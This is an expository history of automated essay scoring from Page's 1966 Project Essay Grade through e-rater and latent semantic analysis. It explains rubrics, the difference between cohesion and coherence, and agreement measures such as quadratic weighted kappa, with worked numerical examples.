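# Automated Essay Scoring from 1966 to the Transformer Era: Statistical Features, Neural Networks and the Neglect of Cohesion and Coherence

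## What is an essay-scoring program asked to do, and how is it judged?

Automated essay scoring (AES) uses a computer program to give an essay the grade that a trained human reader would give it. Ellis Page started the field in 1966 when he proposed a system named Project Essay Grade, and testing organizations have since used AES for examinations such as the GRE, the American admission test for graduate school. They use it largely to save money, because large examinations produce millions of essays, and without a program each one needs at least one trained reader. Teachers can also use programs that score separate qualities of an essay to show students what to fix.

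Early essay-scoring programs combined simple counts, such as the number of words, in a weighted sum. Later ones used larger sets of linguistic measurements, then neural networks that learn their own representation of a text, and most recently large language models (LLMs), general-purpose text generators that a user can instruct in ordinary words to grade an essay. Critics have made much the same complaint throughout, that the programs reward correct language and length but largely miss an essay's argument and how its ideas connect. Judging that complaint requires knowing what human graders look for and how researchers decide that a program grades well.

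### One essay and its grade

Li and Ng (2024) give a real example of a scored essay in *Automated Essay Scoring*, a position paper on the state of the field. The prompt (the question or task an essay answers) gave American school students two views on the effects of computers. The students had to write a letter to their local newspaper stating an opinion and persuading readers to agree. One student argued that computers benefit people because they help with schoolwork, provide entertainment and let people talk to those they cannot visit. The letter is short and full of misspellings, and received a 3 on a scale from 1 to 6.

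The grade comes from a rubric, a written description of what earns each score. In this rubric, a 3 is a "minimally-developed response" with thin reasons that are more general than specific, some organization, few transitions and some awareness of its audience. A 4 needs adequately elaborated reasons and satisfactory organization. A 6 needs fully elaborated reasons with specific details, strong organization and "sophisticated transitional language". Li and Ng justify the 3 by noting that the student takes a position and lists some social networks but never explains how computers improve access to entertainment. They also note that the letter has an introduction, three reasons and a conclusion, but the ideas within each reason connect poorly and it is unclear whether the student wants the editor to do anything.

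### Cohesion and coherence

Li and Ng also find the transitions awkward and repetitive, noting that the student writes "so as you can see" three times. The phrase helps to distinguish cohesion from coherence, which are easily confused. Cohesion is the visible links between sentences, such as connectives, pronouns and repeated words. Coherence is how well the ideas follow from one another and form a whole the reader can understand.

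The letter has plenty of cohesion. "So" marks a conclusion, "they" refers back to "computers", and words for computers, help and entertainment recur throughout. But these links often connect sentences that add little to the argument. Near the end, two sentences in a row open with "So as you can see", and the second draws its conclusion from a sentence that only restates a claim. The letter is not completely incoherent, since a reader can roughly follow what the student means, but much of the argument is missing.

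The concept of cohesion comes from the linguists Halliday and Hasan, in *Cohesion in English* (1976). On their account a cohesive relation arises when one element of a text presupposes another. Jenei (2024), in *Referential Cohesion in Academic Writing*, lists the five types they distinguished:

- reference, as when a pronoun points back to a noun;
- substitution, where a stand-in such as "one" replaces a noun;
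- ellipsis, where the reader supplies words that the writer left out;
- conjunction, the work of "but", "so" and "then";
- lexical cohesion, which comes from repeated or related words.

Halliday and Hasan's simplest example is a recipe in which the cook must wash and core six apples and then put "them" into a dish. In their view, "them" helps to make the two sentences one text because it refers back to the apples.

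Critics thought this was backwards. The word "them" doesn't by itself establish that it means the apples. Readers infer that it does by assuming that the two instructions make sense together, so coherence explains the link. *Cohesion Is Not Coherence* (Carrell, 1982) criticizes the use of cohesion as a measure of coherence. Halliday and Hasan deserve the credit for describing cohesion, but their critics did more to distinguish it sharply from coherence.

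The distinction between cohesion and coherence matters a great deal for a scoring program, because a computer can count connectives far more easily than it can check an inference. The rubric for the computer letter gives some reason to count them. It mentions transitions from level 3 upward, but no level has a separate entry for whether one idea follows from another, although "strong organization" presumably covers part of that.

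### Holistic scores, trait scores and features

The student's 3 is a holistic score, one grade for the essay as a whole. A trait score is a grade for one quality, such as organization, coherence or grammar. Most AES research has focused on holistic scores, but these depend on many traits. In a survey published the same year under the same main title, Li and Ng illustrate this with the GRE rubric for essays that analyze an issue. They extract six traits from its five criteria for the top score: clarity of the thesis, development, persuasiveness, organization, coherence and technical quality. Coherence comes from the requirement of "connecting ideas logically".

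Li and Ng divide such traits into content-based ones, such as persuasiveness and coherence, which depend on what the essay means, and surface ones, such as grammar and fluency, which depend on how it is worded. Grammar can be scored largely with a grammar checker, but scoring persuasiveness may require a deep understanding of the essay. Ke and Ng's earlier survey (2019), also called *Automated Essay Scoring*, listed eleven dimensions of quality in roughly increasing order of difficulty, with grammar near the start. Cohesion, defined as the appropriate use of transition phrases, came eighth, and coherence, defined as appropriate transitions between ideas, came ninth, followed only by clarity of thesis and persuasiveness.

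Most scoring programs before neural networks worked with features, which are numbers computed from the text, such as the word count or the rate of spelling errors. Researchers usually collect essays that people have already graded, compute each essay's features, and fit a formula that predicts the grades from them. The program then applies the formula to new essays. A feature can predict a grade without measuring the quality behind it. For example, each "so as you can see" adds one to a count of connectives, whether or not anything follows from the sentence before. The count still helps the formula if stronger writers tend to use more connectives.

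### Why two raters disagree

Essay-scoring programs are judged against human scores. Organizers of large examinations usually train raters together on the rubric and sample essays, and two raters then score each essay independently. If their scores differ by more than a point, a more experienced reader commonly decides the final score.

Even trained raters often disagree, because the rubric leaves room for judgment. On the computer letter's scale, a 3 has "some organization" and a 4 has "satisfactory organization", and two careful readers can draw that line differently. One reader might have given the letter a 2 for its list-like details, which the rubric mentions at that level, while another might have given weight to its clear position and three distinct reasons. A holistic score also combines different qualities into one number, and the rubric has no fixed weights for them. In published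 comparisons, expert graders gave the same score to between 53% and 81% of essays and came within one point of each other on 97% to 100%.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of a program's success is exact agreement, the share of essays on which the program and the human gave the same score. It is easy to inflate when one score is common. If 70% of the essays on a prompt earned a 3, a program that gave every essay a 3 would reach 70% agreement without examining any of them.

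Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, with 1 as the maximum. Yannakoudakis and Cummins (2015), in *Evaluating the performance of Automated Text Scoring systems*, object that it does not detect systematic error. A program that scored every essay exactly one point too high would correlate perfectly with the human scores but never match them. Correlation can therefore show whether a program ranks essays in the right order, but not whether a student who needs a 4 to pass has received the right score.

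Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) became the standard measure because it corrects for chance and penalizes large misses more than small ones. Its formula, as Li and Ng's survey gives it, is

$$\mathrm{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad W_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(N-1)^2}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the number of essays with human score $i$ and machine score $j$, $E_{ij}$ is the number expected by chance, and $N$ is the number of possible scores. The weight $W_{ij}$ is zero when the scores match and grows with the square of the gap between them.

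Suppose a human and a program both score ten essays from 1 to 3:

| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human 1** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| **Human 2** | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| **Human 3** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Total** | 3 | 5 | 2 | 10 |

The scores match on seven essays, so exact agreement is 70%. On the other three they differ by one point, so the observed squared disagreement is 3. The factor $(N-1)^2$ appears in both sums and cancels.

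The chance figure is the total squared gap expected if the program gave out the same mix of scores at random. The expected count in each cell is the row total times the column total, divided by ten. For essays that the human scored 3 and the machine scored 1, the expected count is 3 × 3 / 10 = 0.9. Each has a squared gap of 4, so the cell contributes 3.6. The six off-diagonal cells contribute 1.5, 2.4, 1.2, 0.8, 3.6 and 1.5, a total of 11. QWK is therefore 1 − 3/11 = 0.73.

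If the machine instead gives a 1 to the one essay that it scored 2 and the human scored 3, exact agreement stays at 70%, but the observed disagreement rises to 6, the expected disagreement rises to 12, and QWK drops to 0.50. A program that gives every essay the same grade gets a QWK of 0.

By a common rule of thumb, a QWK or correlation of 0.70 or higher is good enough for practical use. The reasoning is that at 0.70 the program accounts for roughly half of the variance in scores (0.70 squared is 0.49), as Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) explain in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, a memorandum from the testing organization ETS. The ten-essay example meets this threshold even though three of its ten grades are wrong.

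QWK has its own defects. Yannakoudakis and Cummins compare two sets of 100 essays graded pass or fail, with 80% exact agreement on both. Kappa is 0.60 for the set where 50 essays deserve a pass and 0.49 for the set where 80 do, because the formula attributes more of the agreement to chance when the grades are lopsided. Weighting disagreements by their size does not fix this. They also cite earlier work in which QWK tended to rise with the number of points on the scale, so a QWK of 0.75 on a four-point scale is not equivalent to 0.75 on a much longer one.

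### The ceiling that rater reliability sets

A program cannot agree perfectly with a rater whose scores are partly noise. Casabianca and colleagues define an essay's true score, $T$, as the average score it would get over all possible human ratings. One rater's score, $H$, is the true score plus some error. If the errors of two raters are independent, the correlation between their scores shows how much of the variation comes from the true scores. For a machine score $M$, it follows that

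$$\mathrm{Cor}(M,T) = \frac{\mathrm{Cor}(M,H)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Cor}(H_1,H_2)}}$$

No correlation exceeds 1, so the correlation between the machine's scores and a single rater's cannot exceed the square root of the correlation between two raters' scores. If the raters correlate at 0.70, the ceiling is about 0.84. When the correlation is positive, QWK is never higher than it, so the same ceiling applies to QWK.

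Noisy raters thus lower a good program's measured performance, but the square root in the formula also means that a program can agree with a human rater more closely than a second human does. Casabianca and colleagues studied a short writing task, scored from 0 to 2, from a test of English for schoolchildren. Two human raters correlated at 0.823 with each other, and the automated scores correlated at an estimated 0.993 with the true scores. By the formula, the machine should correlate at about 0.90 with a single rater. It can exceed the human figure simply because its scores lack one person's random error, so higher agreement alone does not show that it grades with more insight.

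The true score is the average verdict of trained raters, so it can still be wrong about an essay. Averaging removes only the errors that differ from rater to rater. If raters as a group favor fluent prose and overlook gaps in the reasoning, the true score will too, and a program that measured only fluency could come close to the ceiling. Its construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the ability it claims to measure, would still be in question. Perelman (2024), in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, makes construct validity his main objection to a much-publicized 2012 comparison of human and machine grading, which never defined writing ability.

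### The ASAP corpus

The computer letter belongs to the corpus on which researchers have tested most later systems. It takes its name from the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), a 2012 contest, and holds nearly 13,000 essays by American students in grades 7 to 10. Two raters scored each essay. Mathias and Bhattacharyya (2018), in *ASAP++*, describe its eight prompts:

| Prompt | Type | Task | Essays | Average words |
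|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Persuasive | Letter on the effects of computers | 1,785 | 350 |
| 2 | Persuasive | Censorship in libraries | 1,800 | 350 |
| 3 | Source-dependent | How a setting affects a cyclist | 1,726 | 150 |
| 4 | Source-dependent | Why an author ends a story as she does | 1,772 | 150 |
| 5 | Source-dependent | The mood of an extract | 1,805 | 150 |
| 6 | Source-dependent | Obstacles to docking airships at the Empire State Building | 1,800 | 150 |
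| 7 | Narrative | A story about patience | 1,569 | 300 |
| 8 | Narrative | A story involving laughter | 723 | 650 |

A source-dependent essay answers a question about a text that the student has just read. Essays in these four sets average 150 words, and Perelman objects that half the samples are one-paragraph responses rather than essays. Ke and Ng also point out that score ranges run from 0–3 on some prompts to 0–60 on another, and that the released files have lost their paragraph breaks, names and most other capitalized words. Without paragraph breaks, a program has less evidence of how a student organized an essay.

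The corpus is also poorly suited to testing whether a program can judge coherence. Only the two narrative prompts originally came with trait scores. Mathias and Bhattacharyya added traits for the other six, but none covers coherence alone. The persuasive essays have a score for organization, and the source-dependent ones have a score for "narrativity", which combines coherence with cohesion. One annotator scored most of the essays. If a trait score differed by two or more points from either original rater's score, a second annotator also scored the essay, and the researchers kept whichever score was closer to the overall grade. That rule pulls the trait scores toward the overall grade, so a program that predicts the overall grade well has an advantage in predicting the trait scores.

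Most work on ASAP has used within-prompt scoring, in which researchers train a program on graded essays for one prompt and test it on other essays for the same prompt. In cross-prompt scoring, the program grades essays on a prompt it was not trained on. Li and Ng report that within-prompt programs often do considerably worse on a new prompt, so each new examination question would need its own batch of human-graded essays. The usual cross-prompt experiment trains on seven ASAP prompts and tests on the eighth, so a program may train partly on stories and then grade arguments under a different rubric. Li and Ng doubt that this setup makes sense. They also note that the great majority of within-prompt models take neither the prompt nor the rubric as input. Such a model learns to grade letters about computers from only the letters and their scores.

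## How could a computer of the 1960s match teachers' grades?

Project Essay Grade (PEG) also worked without the prompt or the rubric. Ellis Page, an educational psychologist at the University of Connecticut, began the project in December 1964. The College Board, which runs American college entrance tests, paid for the pilot, and the US Office of Education later gave a much larger grant. Page had taught high school English in the early 1950s. *Making the Grade* (Viadero, 1995) reports that he remembered spending weekends with a box of papers while the math teachers had none.

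Page explains the project's method most clearly in a 1967 conference paper, *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, where he makes two distinctions. A program can grade content or style, and it can either simulate human ratings, without much concern for how people reach them, or attempt a "master analysis" that finds out what is really in the essay. The early versions of PEG simulated ratings of style.

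Page coined two words to distinguish simulation from analysis. A trin is a quality of intrinsic interest to a human judge, such as aptness of word choice. A prox is something a computer can measure that approximates or correlates with a trin. For word choice, Page's example is the proportion of uncommon words, which a program can find by checking each word against a stored list of common ones.

Page settled for correlates because, he argued in 1966, nobody understood the psychology of judging essays well enough to program it (quoted in Beigman Klebanov and Madnani, 2020, *Automated Evaluation of Writing*). Experts could talk about their judgments with great authority, but their accounts were too fuzzy to translate into code.

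### From punched cards to a predicted grade

For the first trial, Page's team collected 272 essays by students in grades 8 to 12 at an American high school. At least four teachers independently judged the overall quality of each essay. The researchers then listed features that a computer could count and that might correlate with those judgments, and wrote routines in FORTRAN IV to count them. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards for an IBM 7040. The computer stored each sentence, counted its features, added up the counts for the whole essay and applied some simple transformations.

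This produced 30 proxes per essay. Most were very plain: whether the essay had a title, its length in words, the number of paragraphs, and separate counts of commas, dashes, apostrophes and other punctuation. A few needed word lists, such as the counts of prepositions, connective words and common words. Here are eight of them, with figures from the second of two sets of essays by the same students:

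| Prox | Correlation with teachers' grades | Weight in the formula | Consistency between a student's two essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of word length | .53 | .30 | .61 |
| Average word length | .51 | .12 | .62 |
| Common words | −.48 | −.07 | .65 |
| Commas | .34 | .09 | .61 |
| Essay length | .32 | .32 | .55 |
| Spelling errors | −.21 | −.13 | .23 |
| Connective words | .18 | −.02 | .24 |
| Paragraphs | .06 | −.11 | .42 |

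Spread of word length is the standard deviation, which measures how much the words in an essay vary in length. Students wrote two essays about a month apart, and the last column shows how far those who scored high on a prox in one also scored high on it in the other.

The weights come from multiple regression, so nobody has to choose them in advance. A regression program takes the 30 numbers for every essay, along with the teachers' grades. It multiplies each prox's number by a weight, adds the products, and finds the weights that minimize the total squared difference between these sums and the teachers' grades.

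These weights apply to standardized numbers, meaning that each prox is expressed as a distance from the average essay, in standard deviations. Suppose an essay is one standard deviation longer than average. Its word lengths vary by half a standard deviation more than average, it has one standard deviation fewer commas, and it is average in everything else. Its predicted grade is

$$0.32 \times 1 + 0.30 \times 0.5 + 0.09 \times (-1) = 0.38$$

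standard deviations above the mean. If the teachers' grades averaged 3 with a standard deviation of 1, the formula would predict 3.38. The subject of the essay doesn't enter the sum anywhere.

A prox can correlate well with grades and still get a small weight, because its weight reflects what it adds once the formula has the other 29. Average word length and spread of word length carry much of the same information, so the regression put most of the weight on one of them. The number of commas correlates more strongly with grades than essay length does but has less than a third of its weight, presumably because longer essays have more commas and the formula already included length.

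### How good was the match?

The 30 proxes together had a multiple correlation of .71 with the teachers' grades in each of the two sets of essays. This is the correlation between the formula's predictions and the actual grades. Its square is about .50, so the formula accounted for about half of the variation in the grades.

Page's published weights show which proxes explained the variation in teachers' grades. In a regression on standardized variables, multiplying each prox's weight by its correlation with the grades and adding up the products gives the share of variation explained. Page's 30 products add up to .504, the square of PEG's multiple correlation of .71. The two measures of word length and the count of common words contribute .254, about half of the total. Essay length adds another .102, a dependence that later researchers would study closely. Connective words and the number of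 paragraphs both contribute slightly less than zero. This is only one way to divide the credit among overlapping proxes, but by this method vocabulary and length account for about 70% of the variation PEG explained.

A multiple correlation also overstates the formula's accuracy, because a regression with 30 adjustable weights will pick up some chance patterns in the essays it was fitted to. The standard correction reduces .71 to about .67. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani give an adjusted figure of .65 for the version Page described in 1966, which used 32 features and 276 essays.

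Page's own check was stricter. He fitted the weights on 138 essays and used them to grade 138 others by different students. He then printed the correlations among five judges, four teachers and the computer, under the heading "Which One is the Computer?" Summarized by judge, they look like this:

| Judge | Average correlation with the other four | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | .51 | .44 | .57 |
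| B | .55 | .51 | .61 |
| C | .50 | .48 | .53 |
| D | .52 | .44 | .59 |
| E | .57 | .49 | .61 |

Page wrote that the five judges were indistinguishable for practical purposes. He later revealed that judge C was the computer. Its correlations with the four teachers average .50, the lowest average in the table, though judge A's is .51. The correlations between the six pairs of teachers average .55. So the computer was a little worse than a typical teacher and about as good as the weakest, and with only 138 essays the gap could easily be due to chance.

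The comparison was easy to pass partly because the teachers agreed so little. By Casabianca and colleagues' formula for true scores, the computer's correlation with the teachers' true scores would be .50 divided by the square root of .55, or about .68, compared with about .74 for a single teacher. On the same figures, the computer's grades would correlate at about .62 with the average of the four teachers' grades, if the teachers spread their grades equally widely. That is a fairer estimate than .71 of how well PEG could grade essays it had not seen, though Page was right that fitting 30 weights on only 138 essays put it at a disadvantage.

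By May 1967 the team had raised the multiple correlation from about .71 to about .77, and Page concluded that the newest programs apparently did better than an individual expert teacher. That may have been true, but a multiple correlation measures the fit to the essays used to set the weights. The cross-check on new essays is more direct evidence, and it doesn't show that the programs did better than a teacher.

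### The trait that PEG predicted worst

Critics doubted that a computer could assess anything beyond mechanics, often citing creativity. In 1966 Page's team therefore had 32 Connecticut English teachers rate 256 essays on five traits, partly adapted from Paul Diederich's work. Diederich and his colleagues had earlier asked 53 readers from different professions to sort student essays by merit, without defining merit. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani describe five "schools of thought" among those readers, one of which gave the most weight to form, including organization and coherence.

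Page's traits were ideas, organization, style, mechanics and creativity. Coherence did not get a rating of its own. Eight teachers independently rated each essay on a five-point scale for each trait, and the team ran a regression with the same 30 proxes to predict the pooled ratings:

| Trait | Reliability of the eight teachers | Multiple correlation | After correction for 30 proxes | After correction for unreliable ratings too |
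|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas or content | .75 | .72 | .68 | .78 |
| Organization | .75 | .62 | .55 | .64 |
| Style | .79 | .73 | .69 | .77 |
| Mechanics | .85 | .69 | .64 | .69 |
| Creativity | .72 | .71 | .66 | .78 |

Organization has the lowest correlation in every column. Page nevertheless argued that after the last correction, difficult traits such as creativity and organization "no longer seem to suffer". He attributed the problem to the teachers' ratings rather than to the program.

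The correction is legitimate. Like the formula for true scores, it divides each correlation by the square root of the teachers' reliability. Unreliable ratings do explain the lower correlation for creativity, which had the least reliable ratings of the five traits and rises to .78 after correction, level with ideas. But the teachers rated organization as reliably as ideas, at .75 each, so unreliability can't explain why its correlation is lower. The correction raises both correlations by the same proportion, and organization reaches only .64. Squaring the corrected correlations shows that the proxes account for about 61% of the dependable differences between essays in ideas and only about 41% in organization.

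Still, .64 is high for a formula with almost no information about organization. If someone shuffled an essay's sentences within and between paragraphs but kept the title and the number of paragraphs, the argument would probably stop making sense. The word count, number of commas, average sentence length, spread of word length and every other prox would stay the same, so PEG would give the essay the same grade.

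The proxes could partly predict how well an essay was organized because students with large vocabularies who write at length are often also better at ordering their ideas. Judges who form an overall opinion of an essay also tend to let it influence their score for each trait, and PEG was good at predicting overall opinions. This influence can't be the whole explanation, since Page's analysis found that teachers rated the same essay differently on different traits to a statistically significant degree. Page published no separate weights for organization, so it isn't possible to say which proxes contributed most to predicting it.

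A formula based on word lengths, punctuation and spelling errors predicted teachers' creativity grades better than their mechanics grades. Either these counts are a surprisingly good guide to originality, or the teachers gave high creativity marks to fluent writers with large vocabularies.

### Word order, content and the complete grader

Connective words were the nearest thing in PEG to a measure of cohesion. Teachers gave somewhat higher grades to essays with more of them (a correlation of .18), but their weight was −.02 in a formula that included the other proxes. Longer essays contain more words of most kinds, so essay length may already have accounted for the connectives' relationship with grades. Students' use of connectives also varied, with a consistency of only .24 between a student's two essays.

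Page acknowledged that the programs had "largely ignored order and sequence in the essays", although word order matters constantly to a human reader. He defended the omission by comparing essay grading with machine translation, which had disappointed its funders after 15 years of work. Unlike a translation, a grade doesn't have to account for every nuance of a text, so a program can grade essays without doing most of what a reader does.

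The omission shows in the feedback Page thought computers would soon give. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani reprint his sample comment to a student named John. It corrects two misspellings, lists overused words, criticizes his use of only declarative sentences, and notes that the title is missing, but it gives no advice on his reasoning. Page had raised the objection about content himself in 1966, when he asked whether graders shouldn't check that students make sense "above and beyond their using commas in the right places".

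His answer was a ten-step plan for what he called a hypothetical complete essay grader. Several steps dealt with the links between sentences. After a dictionary and a parser had worked out the grammatical role of each word, a routine named REFER would find what each pronoun most likely referred to. Two more, KERNEL and STRUC, would break the essay into elementary propositions and record the relations among them, including emphasis, subordination and cause. EQUIV would attach weighted synonyms to each word so that the program could recognize an idea in different wording. CONTNT would then compare the student's propositions and relations with those of a master essay and count the matches.

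In Halliday and Hasan's recipe, REFER would connect "them" to the six apples. KERNEL would produce something like "the cook washes the apples", "the cook cores the apples" and "the cook puts the apples into a dish", and STRUC would record how these steps relate. REFER and EQUIV deal with cohesion, while STRUC comes much closer to coherence because it would represent whether one statement is given as the cause of another.

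CONTNT scores an essay by its resemblance to a master essay. This makes sense for a history question with an expected answer, but less sense for a letter to a newspaper about computers, where students can argue either side for many different reasons. A good argument missing from the master essay would match poorly.

In 1967 the plan was out of reach because, as Page acknowledged, four of its most important routines were far from perfected in any existing program. The team's smaller experiments addressed other questions. Donald Marcotte built a phrase analyzer and found that clichés made little difference to the judges. Jack Hiller counted words that signal vagueness or opinionated writing and found, as he had predicted, that they were associated with lower grades. Dieter Paulus concluded that elaborate statistical refinement of the proxes might be a waste of time and that big improvements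 would have to come from elsewhere.

### Why PEG lay idle, and how it came back

PEG met skepticism almost immediately. In 1965 Junius Davis wrote *Look Upon Ayodha*, a ten-page critique for ETS of three papers that the Connecticut group had given at a symposium that year. Writing teachers were harsher. According to Haswell, in *Automatons and Automated Scoring*, they immediately called the work misguided, trivial and a dead end, then mostly stopped discussing it. From 1968 to 1988, contributors to the general journals for college writing teachers who discussed programs that analyze students' prose wrote only about grammar checkers, style checkers or readability formulas. Haswell, a writing teacher himself, thinks the silence was a mistake because it left the field to testing companies.

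The practical obstacles probably mattered more. Students wrote by hand, so someone had to type every essay onto cards before a computer could grade it, and few schools had access to a computer. The government's interest also moved to other projects. "The technology was not there," Page told Viadero. History of Information's online chronology, *Ellis Batten Page Begins Automated Essay Scoring*, attributes the delay to cost, which did not fall far enough until the 1990s.

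Page, by then at Duke University, resumed the project once microcomputers had spread, and in 1993 he founded a company, Tru-Judge, to sell the system. His team added parsers and several dictionaries. ETS then commissioned a blind test on 1,314 essays from the Praxis examinations, which many American states use to license teachers. Page's team used 1,014 of the essays to set the weights. For the other 300, ETS collected six human ratings each and kept them from the team until the experiment ended. PEG's scores correlated at about .88 with the average of the six judges, and predicted that average better than pools of two or three judges did. Outperforming three judges on new essays is a much stronger result than matching the weakest of four, although the .88 isn't comparable with the .50 of the 1960s, which measured agreement with single teachers.

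It is harder to tell whether the new PEG gave more weight to how ideas connect. Page and his colleagues told Viadero they did not plan to disclose what the program measured, partly to keep teachers from coaching students on it. One indication came from a student, Nicolas Wright, who got a high score for a grammatical essay arguing that an outdoor recreation club would endanger children because of rabid aardvarks and tsunamis in the swimming pools. The researchers replied that few students would risk this in a real examination, and that the program could flag odd essays for a person to read. Page recommended that, for the time being, at least one human judge look at every essay the computer graded.

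## How did programs begin to measure what an essay says?

Page's plan for a complete grader included a routine that would compare a student's statements with those in a master essay. Extracting statements from prose was still very hard in the 1990s, so researchers borrowed an easier method from programs that search document collections. They compared the words in a student's essay with the words in essays that people had already graded. Such search programs treat a text as a bag of words, a record of which words it contains and how often, without their order.

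### Matching vocabulary

ETS used this idea in e-rater, a program that began scoring essays for the GMAT, the American business school admission test, alongside human readers in 1999. The technique is content vector analysis, and Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, set out its steps. The program first sorts the training essays on a prompt by score, which usually makes six groups. It then gives each word $i$ a weight in each score group $s$:

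$$W_{is} = \frac{F_{is}}{\mathrm{MaxF}_s} \times \log\frac{N}{N_i}$$

$F_{is}$ is the number of times the word occurs in the group's essays, and $\mathrm{MaxF}_s$ is the count for the group's most frequent word. $N$ is the total number of training essays across all groups, and $N_i$ is the number that contain the word. The first factor is larger for words that occur often in the group's essays. The second is larger for words that few essays contain, and is zero for a word that appears in every essay. A new essay gets its weights the same way, from its own word counts.

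Each list of weights is a vector, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with one dimension per word. The cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how similar they are:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The cosine is 1 when two texts use the weighted words in the same proportions and 0 when they have none in common. Repeating the whole essay would not change the cosine.

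Suppose there are 100 training essays on the effects of computers, 50 with high scores and 50 with low ones, and the program looks at only three words. With logarithms to base 10, the counts and weights might be:

| Word | Training essays with the word | log(N/Nᵢ) | High group: count, weight | Low group: count, weight | New essay: count, weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| computer | 80 | 0.10 | 60, 0.10 | 50, 0.10 | 5, 0.10 |
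| research | 20 | 0.70 | 30, 0.35 | 5, 0.07 | 2, 0.28 |
| fun | 40 | 0.40 | 12, 0.08 | 30, 0.24 | 2, 0.16 |

In the new essay, "research" occurs twice and the most frequent word five times, so its weight is 2/5 × 0.70 = 0.28. The cosine with the high group is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.10 + 0.28 \times 0.35 + 0.16 \times 0.08}{0.338 \times 0.373} = 0.96$$

and the same sum for the low group gives 0.75. The essay's vocabulary is closer to that of the good essays, mostly because of "research". "Computer" is the most frequent word in all three columns but makes little difference, because most essays use it.

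With six groups, e-rater computes six cosines and derives two features from them, the score of the group that the essay resembles most and the essay's cosine with the highest-scoring group. The 2006 version combined these with eight other features, and the two made up about 15% of the total weight on average.

Content vector analysis counts only exact word matches. A student who writes "investigations" gets no credit for resembling essays that use "research", because the formula treats any two different words as unrelated.

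### Latent semantic analysis

Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at the University of Colorado, and his colleagues measured what an essay says with latent semantic analysis (LSA), which uses the passages words appear in to estimate how similar their meanings are. *An Introduction to Latent Semantic Analysis* (Landauer, Foltz and Laham, 1998) demonstrates the method on the titles of nine technical memos, five about how people use computers and four about graph theory, a branch of mathematics.

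A small example starts with a table that has a row for each of 12 words and a column for each title. Each cell gives the number of times the word appears in the title, and most cells are zero. In a full-scale analysis, the columns are passages from an encyclopedia or textbook, and a preliminary step gives more weight to informative words.

A technique called singular value decomposition then splits the table $X$ into three smaller tables whose product is $X$:

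$$X = W S P'$$

$W$ gives each word a coordinate on each of nine dimensions, $P$ does the same for each title, and $S$ holds a scaling value for each dimension, from largest to smallest. Multiplying the three tables together reproduces the original table exactly. LSA keeps only the dimensions with the largest scaling values, two in this demonstration, and multiplies the reduced tables to get the closest approximation that two dimensions allow.

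Two dimensions can't record every detail of the table, so words that appear in similar company end up with similar rows. The word "human", for example, does not occur in the title "A survey of user opinion of computer system response time", so its original count is 0. The rebuilt value is

$$0.22 \times 3.34 \times 0.61 + (-0.11) \times 2.54 \times 0.17 = 0.40$$

where 0.22 and −0.11 are the coordinates of "human", 0.61 and 0.17 are those of the title, and 3.34 and 2.54 are the scaling values. The count rises because the title contains "computer" and "system", which occur with "human" in other titles.

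"Human" and "user" never appear in the same title, and the correlation between their rows in the original table is −.38. In the rebuilt table it is .94, while the correlation between "human" and the graph theory term "minors" falls from −.29 to −.83. The program thus links "human" to "user" without a dictionary.

To grade an essay, LSA represents it as the average of its words' vectors, which typically have a few hundred dimensions. Two essays that make similar points in different words can therefore have similar vectors.

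### Scoring by the nearest essays

Landauer, Foltz and Laham built the Intelligent Essay Assessor (IEA) on this method and sold it through their company, Knowledge Analysis Technologies. They describe its scoring in a later chapter, Landauer, Laham and Foltz (2003), *Automated Scoring and Annotation of Essays with the Intelligent Essay Assessor*. The program finds the graded essays, typically ten, that have the highest cosines with the new one. It then averages their grades, giving closer essays more weight. With just three neighbors, graded 4, 4 and 3, and cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the result would be

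$$\frac{0.9 \times 4 + 0.8 \times 4 + 0.7 \times 3}{0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7} = 3.7$$

The IEA combines this average with the length of the essay's vector, which its developers interpret as the amount of relevant knowledge in the essay, and adds smaller measures of style and mechanics.

The best evidence that the method measures knowledge comes from an experiment in Landauer, Laham and colleagues (1997), *How Well Can Passage Meaning be Derived without Using Word Order*. They asked 94 undergraduates to write about 250 words on the anatomy, function and purpose of the human heart. Two professional readers from ETS independently scored each essay from 1 to 5 for how much the student knew and correctly conveyed. The students also took a 40-point short-answer test on the same subject. The researchers built the LSA space from 27 encyclopedia articles and scored each essay by comparing it with the other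 students' essays:

| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The two readers | .77 |
| LSA and reader 1 | .68 |
| LSA and reader 2 | .77 |
| Average of the readers and the short-answer test | .70 |
| LSA and the short-answer test | .81 |

The last two rows matter most because the short-answer test is a separate measure of what the students knew, whereas agreement with readers could come from the readers' shared habits of judgment. LSA appeared to predict the test better than the readers did. The 2003 chapter, however, reports a tie. It covers 188 essays because each student wrote one before and one after reading an article. LSA correlated with the test at .76 and the two readers at an average of .77, which is still a strong result for a method that ignores word order.

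The IEA also did well at scoring standardized tests. For one GMAT question, the developers trained the program on 403 graded essays and tested it on 292 others. Its scores correlated with a single reader's at .84, compared with .86 between two readers. It did worse on some smaller sets. On essays about Sigmund Freud and Carl Rogers from a clinical psychology course at the University of South Africa, the readers' scores correlated with each other at .89 and .88, but the program's scores correlated with a single reader's at only .78 and .68.

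### Grading as text classification

Other researchers treated grading as a sorting problem, using methods already common for sorting documents by topic. Larkey's 1998 classifiers estimated from an essay's words how likely it was to be good or bad. Their grades matched the final human grades about as well as human graders matched each other.

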